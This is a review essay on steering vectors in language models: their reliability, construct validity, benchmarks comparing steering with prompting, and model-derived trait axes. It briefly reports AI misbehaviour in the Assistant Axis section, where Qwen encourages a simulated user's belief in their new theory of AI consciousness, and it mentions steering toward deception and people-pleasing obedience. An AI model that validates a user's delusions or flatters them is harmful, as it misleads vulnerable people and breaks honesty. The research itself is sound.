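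A vague category can make a vector unreliable. Suppose the firm's examples of prudence are an equal mixture of foresight, risk avoidance and a measured tone, and the model represents these along three perpendicular directions. The difference-of-means vector then has a cosine of only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each direction. For k such components, the cosine is 1/√k, or 0.45 for five.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that this kind of agreement predicts success. They steered a Llama 2 model on 36 datasets, and about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. When the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions, the effects were larger and fewer answers moved the wrong way. But agreement between pairs does not show that a vector represents the trait it is named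 after. If every prudent example is longer than its partner, the shared direction may reflect length rather than prudence.

Collecting more examples stabilises a steering vector only within one prompt format. With 200 or more examples in the same format, Braun and colleagues got practically identical vectors, with cosines above 0.99. When they changed the format but kept the examples, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, though the vectors steered about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, attributes unreliability to behaviours that a single straight direction cannot capture. But a badly defined behaviour would also produce example pairs that point in scattered directions, so the geometry alone cannot show whether the problem lies in the model or the category.

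### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Bhattarai and Alhanai compared several predictors of success on multiple-choice questions. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (variance within one group + variance within the other)

where v is the difference of means and each variance is a total over all the numbers in the activations. Its correlation with steering success was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of the six models. The agreement measure that Braun and colleagues had used did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. An estimate of how many dimensions the differences between examples occupied did much worse, at 0.16 to 0.39.

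Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known "true" direction to find out why the ratio worked. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. But only one feature systematically separated the two groups in the simulation. If prudent examples also differ from imprudent ones in length, a high ratio may mean that the vector captures length cleanly.

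In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about separation. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also tests 50 behaviours and reports an equally weak relationship, so it is probably another version of this work rather than independent evidence.

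Bas and Novak measured separation as a raw difference between averages, which ignores the scatter within each group. Noise can also push two averages apart when there are few examples. For a vegan persona, adding examples reduced the raw difference but improved steering. Bas and Novak describe the measure in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which they used.

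They also defined success as the average trait score after steering, rather than the improvement in that score. A behaviour the model already displayed would therefore count as a success even if the vector did nothing. Bhattarai and Alhanai instead measured how much the model's preferences changed with the dose, so both findings can be true.

### Broad targets and exact ones

Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply asking the same model for the behaviour in the prompt. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100:

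| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering works for dispositions within the model but cannot supply facts about a person. Personality traits may also be easier for a judge to find, since many answers could pass as extraverted but few sound like Marie Curie. Steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted answers. An enthusiastic answer that ignores the question can still get full marks for extraversion. The ranking is uncertain, because personas and matters of style reached higher peaks than personality traits in a separate analysis of doses.

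*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that sets the same goal at three levels of detail. In one example, the model should express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing choices as its own at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. The table shows personality results for a Gemma model. Scores range from 0 to 4 and combine the target behaviour, fluency and how well the model follows the user's instructions.

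| Method | Broad goal | Way of expressing it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The difference of means matched prompting at the first two levels and failed completely at the third. Adding the same vector at every token is poorly suited to producing a rare word once, in the right place. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found a similar pattern across 36 vectors, which worked best for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text.

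Weak constructs may inflate the successes of simple steering vectors, which do best on broad targets, where a judge has the most freedom to decide what counts. A score of 3.10 for personality may reflect real control, a lenient rubric, or both. A weak construct doesn't explain the failure at the third level, because anyone can check whether a word is present.

### Tests without a right answer

Psychometric methods can help separate a common effect from the attributes that researchers want to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which mostly tracked the models' size because larger models do better on nearly everything. A researcher could mistake this factor for general intelligence.

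Kearns proposed a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and these capabilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. This model fitted the scores better, after allowing for its complexity, and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on size trends. In a table of steering effects, dose and elaboration could play the role of size, and researchers could measure and allow for both before naming whatever remains. A good fit would still not prove the names right, since even coin tosses have fitted a model of ability.

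Some evaluations have no correct score to compare with. Economists have this problem when they ask people what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers, so they check whether the answers change as theory predicts. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these checks to six language models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-water policy at a given annual tax. Support should fall as the tax rises, and the acceptable tax should not fall when the policy delivers more or the household is richer.

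Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When Alexander and Kling instead asked it for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, even for a richer household. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score, but valued the policies at about four and six times as much as people in the original survey did. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

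The accounting firm could test its vector the same way. A more prudent assistant should recommend more checks as the possible loss grows, but should not add checks where a mistake would cost nothing. It should also never prefer a plan that costs more and protects the client less. A vector that only made answers sound measured would not be expected to produce this pattern.

### Checks before using the name

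A report on the firm's vector would need the following before it could fairly use the word "prudence":

1. A definition that separates prudence from its neighbours, with examples where they come apart. A blunt warning can be prudent, and a soothing letter can be reckless.
2. Two groups of examples matched for length, topic, source and answer letter, and a second vector built from a different source of text to see whether it has the same effects.
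3. A full table of effects, with vectors for at least two neighbouring traits and a column for elaboration. The doses should disturb the model's other predictions about equally.
4. The share of prompts on which the vector had the wrong effect, and its cost to other abilities. Raj chose doses meant to cost no more than three percentage points on three benchmarks, but accuracy on a separate maths test still fell by about ten points on average.
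5. Scores for free text or actions from people, or from a judge that the researchers have checked against people, with no indication of which vector produced which answer.
6. Predictions, written down in advance, about when the vector should have a large effect and when it should have none.
7. A claim no wider than the tests. Gao and colleagues recommend different evidence for different claims, so if the firm has used only multiple-choice questions with fixed letters, it can report a change in those scores, but not yet a more prudent assistant.

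## Does a steering target have to match a real division?

The accounting firm's "prudence" vector could do well on every check even if prudence were only a convenient label for several separate habits. Gold and lead differ whether or not anyone cares about the difference, whereas which plants count as weeds depends on what people want. Gardeners still find the category useful. Researchers disagree about which kind of category a steering vector needs. Some trust the categories that people have built into language, some want categories drawn from the model itself, and others would accept any category whose effects they can predict.

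### A scale from Coke to Pepsi

The volunteer ratings of fictional characters that Geng and colleagues used included some odd scales, such as one from "Coke" to "Pepsi". Psychologists don't regard this as a dimension of personality, but the researchers extracted a vector for it from their Qwen model, just as they did for cruelty and kindness. The scale also passed their quality control, which required a second model to rate at least ten responses as clearly "Coke" and at least ten as clearly "Pepsi".

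Of the 414 initial scales, 385 gave a usable vector. This is unsurprising, because subtracting one average from another always gives a vector unless the averages are identical. A vector's existence is therefore almost no evidence that its category is real.

Geng and colleagues also ran a stricter test, checking whether each scale resembled the same other scales in the model as in the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was 0.80, and for the scale from "empath" to "psychopath" it was 0.92. For Coke–Pepsi it was 0.096, which ranked 379th out of 385.

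This test exposed a dubious scale that the extraction method had accepted, but some sensible scales also scored low. The correlation was only 0.148 for "leisurely" to "hurried" and 0.012 for "insider" to "outsider". Hurrying depends heavily on the situation, so a rating of how hurried a character is in general may mean little. A sensible category can therefore score low because it doesn't suit this kind of rating.

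### Categories carried by language

The argument for using human categories has four steps:

1. People invent words for the differences between people that matter to them, and use those words fairly consistently.
2. To predict text well, a model has to learn which traits people attribute to whom, and which traits they expect to go together.
3. A well-trained model will therefore represent these categories.
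4. A developer who finds a category's direction can use it to change how the model behaves.

There is good evidence for the third step, but it does not settle which categories models learn, and a developer could cite it in favour of five vectors, three or one. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh and colleagues, 2024) recovered all of the Big Five traits from the probabilities that models give to personality adjectives. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2023) also used language models to analyse trait words, but recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly and inconsistently. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) reports one broad dimension of social desirability, which correlated at 0.86 with the general factor from earlier research on people.

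The fourth step is weaker, because learning how people describe a trait is different from having it. A biographer can know everything people say about courage and still lack it. Liu and colleagues argue that analysing a model's probabilities for adjectives is more like studying a person's vocabulary than observing their behaviour.

The best reply is that a language model acts by producing text. If an agent's next output is a command to run a test, then predicting what a careful programmer would type and acting carefully can be the same thing. But the model may have learned more about how careful people are described than about how they act. For example, when Han and colleagues prompted models to take on a self-controlled character, the models described themselves differently but did not reliably change the risks they took.

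People show this kind of mismatch in areas such as self-control and risk preference, where a review cited by Liu and colleagues found that self-reports and behaviour correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. Because models may show it too, a developer has to test the fourth step separately, by measuring actions.

The Coke–Pepsi vector did not fit the volunteers' ratings. Someone who trusts the categories in language can explain this by pointing out that people seldom write about Pepsi personalities, so the model had little to learn. But this defence relies on the pattern of similarities, which Geng and colleagues did not connect to behaviour by steering, so even a correlation of 0.92 would leave the fourth step untested.

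### Categories drawn from the model

Liu and colleagues start from the origin of the human categories:

1. Psychologists derived traits such as the Big Five from the ways in which people differ.
2. Models need not vary in the same ways, especially since developers train them all to be helpful and friendly.
3. The categories that best organise a model's behaviour may therefore have no human counterpart.
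4. Researchers should look for those categories in the model's own behaviour or activations.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, provide strong evidence for the second step. They compared five Big Five questionnaires for how well their content suited language models, then gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them.

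This is a good reason not to rank models by their Big Five scores, but a weaker reason not to steer with the traits. If every house on a street is at 20°C, temperature can't distinguish the houses, but each thermostat can still change it. Similarly, developers may have made all their models agreeable without removing whatever could be used to make one less agreeable.

Müller and Sütterlin (2025), in *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, tried to find the models' own personality factors. They held 400 interview-like conversations with various models, had the models' behaviour rated on personality adjectives, and applied factor analysis to the ratings. The five resulting factors were antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness.

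Müller and Sütterlin conclude that models and humans have different traits, but the two lists overlap. Conscientiousness is on both, antagonism sounds like low agreeableness, and negative introversion sounds close to low extraversion. Simple-mindedness looks less familiar, though it might only reflect the inclusion of some weaker models. The study also used adjectives that psychologists commonly use to describe people, so a trait unique to models could appear only if one of those words happened to fit it.

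In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a category specific to models. They asked Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis of difference between the averages ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. Each model's ordinary assistant persona lay near the consultant end. The roles' positions along this axis correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models.

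No personality questionnaire for people would include this axis, because people have no default assistant persona to depart from. The axis was also useful for controlling the model's behaviour. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen encouraged them. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages but stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, Qwen responded more cautiously.

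Axes of this kind still depend on what researchers sample. A list containing only professions could not have produced an axis with ghosts at one end. Lu and colleagues drew up their list with help from Claude, another language model, and say it is probably incomplete. They also found that the axes after the main one were less similar across models, with Gemma's third axis nearly perpendicular to those of Qwen and Llama. Liu and colleagues' results also depend on sampling, because they chose their 20 behavioural patterns from human questionnaires.

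The choice of words matters as much as the choice of situations. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) used software to sort 2,818 personality adjectives into six groups by the similarity of their numerical representations. The most cohesive group included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". These words are all negative in meaning, but they also share negative prefixes, and the researchers suspect that basic features of words shaped the groups more than psychology did.

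Bouguettaya and Stuart then counted trait words in a million Reddit comments. One of the six groups accounted for more than 83% of the words in most forums, so the groups barely distinguished one forum from another. A list of 50 Big Five adjectives distinguished them better, but this only modestly supports the Big Five, because word counts reflect what people discuss as well as what they are like. The ADHD forum, for example, had the highest share of words about conscientiousness, perhaps because its members often write about struggling to stay organised. The study does show that removing psychologists from the process does not necessarily produce better categories.

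Language and the model also overlap as sources of categories. Lu and colleagues ran a version of Gemma without assistant training on the same role-played responses and found nearly identical axes. The contrast between consultants and ghosts probably came from human writing, and later training placed the assistant at one end of it.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis, the method behind the role axes, finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. It needs no labels, but someone has to interpret the directions afterwards.

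Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, tested whether directions found by sampling a model's answers match the style controls people want. They had a model answer each prompt 30 times, with enough randomness to vary the answers, and found the two main directions along which the answers differed. A second model named each direction after reading text steered towards either end. Separately, people listed the style controls they wanted for the same prompts.

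In the best model, Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched something that people had requested. Applying the same method to numerical representations of the finished texts instead of the model's activations gave 38.4%, so the activations seem to contain information about style that this simpler analysis missed. But the match rate was only 35.3% in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where the main differences concerned the structure of the answers. The matching was also fairly loose, since "snarkiness" counted as "sarcasm", and the percentage fell steadily under stricter rules.

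Keeping only the two largest differences can miss small ones that matter. People asked for 3.9 controls per prompt on average, and the two directions covered 43.6% of a typical person's list. For example, an agent checking its work before sending it might change only one sentence in a long answer, so this difference could rank far below length or formality.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied to queries, can look for many more directions at once, and they don't have to be perpendicular. It rewrites an activation h as a longer list of numbers f, called features, and then tries to rebuild h from them. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, give the basic version, which in simplified notation is

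f = σ(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

where E, D, b and c are learned numbers, σ is a function such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. The network therefore has to describe each activation with a few features from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single recognisable thing. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, which a developer can add like any other steering vector.

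The same three researchers, Zhang, Wang and Su, later applied this to the Big Five in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026). They used an existing autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each trait, they compared 500 pairs of sentences, each pair describing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation, and kept the features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. They steered with these features and selected one per trait for the main test, in which the model advised people in realistic situations.

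The table shows the percentage of valid answers that were the high-trait option. The first number in each pair is for steering up and the second for steering down.

| Trait | No steering | Single feature | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 42.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 71.5 / 76.3 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 29.5 / 14.3 |
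| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 92.9 / 12.7 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 61.4 / 35.2 |

The features moved every trait in both intended directions, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. The difference of means lowered conscientiousness and extraversion whichever way the researchers steered. Its score of 92.9 for neuroticism is almost meaningless, because only 14% of those answers were valid.

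The difference of means had a much larger effect than the single features on agreeableness and openness, and about 94% or more of its answers were valid. The feature for openness had almost no effect. The features also had an advantage in the comparison, because Zhang and colleagues chose them partly for their steering effects but tested the difference of means only at one standard dose and at the layer of the chosen feature.

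Most features that detected a trait could not be used to control it. Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidates and judged that only 138 produced a clear and suitable change. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, but adding it barely changed what the model wrote.

The experiment was only partly bottom-up. The autoencoder learned its features without personality labels, but the researchers then searched those features for the Big Five. With tens of thousands of features per layer, they would probably have found matches for many other lists of traits, perhaps even arbitrary ones. Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder learns. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that one feature in a small autoencoder could split into several in a larger one, so we can't count a model's traits by counting its features.

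Autoencoders may be more useful for checking a steering vector than for replacing it. Liu and colleagues trained one to inspect their two axes for low organisation, both of which had made Llama leave the groceries in their bags. The rationale-based axis aligned with a feature for improvising, while the action-based axis aligned with a feature for indifference, which was active on phrases such as "I don't care". This would give a developer reason to rename the action-based axis before using it.

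### Useful without being natural

A developer might reply that a steering target doesn't have to match a real division as long as the vector works. Developers want to change what a model does, and they can do that without a theory of its personality. A category can be worth changing even if it combines several things with different causes, as socioeconomic status does. So a vector is a good tool if it changes the combination predictably in the situations that matter.

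Some lawn weedkillers work this way, killing broad-leaved plants and sparing grass. No chemical can detect whether a gardener wants a plant, but most unwanted plants in a lawn are broad-leaved, so the product works there. In a flower bed it would kill many of the flowers, because they are broad-leaved too.

A combined score can rise even if only one of its parts does. Suppose the accounting firm defines prudence as the average of foresight, risk avoidance and a measured tone, and its assistant scores 0.4 on each. The average rises to 0.6 if all three scores rise to 0.6, but also if tone alone rises to 1.0, in which case the assistant foresees no more problems than before.

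A different formula helps only a little. In 2010 the United Nations began combining the three parts of its Human Development Index (health, education and income) with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one part would compensate less for a low score on another. For the assistant with the improved tone, that would give

(0.4 × 0.4 × 1.0)^(1/3) ≈ 0.54

which is still well above 0.4. The firm would learn more by reporting the three parts separately.

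Someone who cares only about predictable effects can accept this and require the vector to raise the same parts in every situation. That requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because two tendencies can produce the same choices in one test and different choices elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that steering meant to make a model give in to relieve pressure could drift into obedience or people-pleasing. All three might lead the model to back down in an argument, but an obedient model would also follow a bad instruction from a calm user, when there was no pressure to relieve. Liu and colleagues therefore want a vector to change behaviour through the intended motive as well as in the intended direction.

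Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that a broad trait can have an orderly set of effects. When they used their five features on a separate test of social skills, steering towards extraversion improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but made the model worse at managing details. They regard this as consistent with research on people. But they say the same of the results for neuroticism, even though steering towards it improved the model's capacity for social warmth, which few people would have guessed. The pattern would be more convincing if they had written down their predictions first.

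Even the Coke–Pepsi vector could meet a standard of predictable effects. If it reliably made advertising copy sound younger, an agency could use it. But nobody could have guessed that effect from the label, so "youthful tone" would be a better name. "Prudence" is a riskier label than "Pepsi" because it seems to describe what the vector does. An accountant who sees it will expect the assistant to catch problems early, and so may check its work less carefully.
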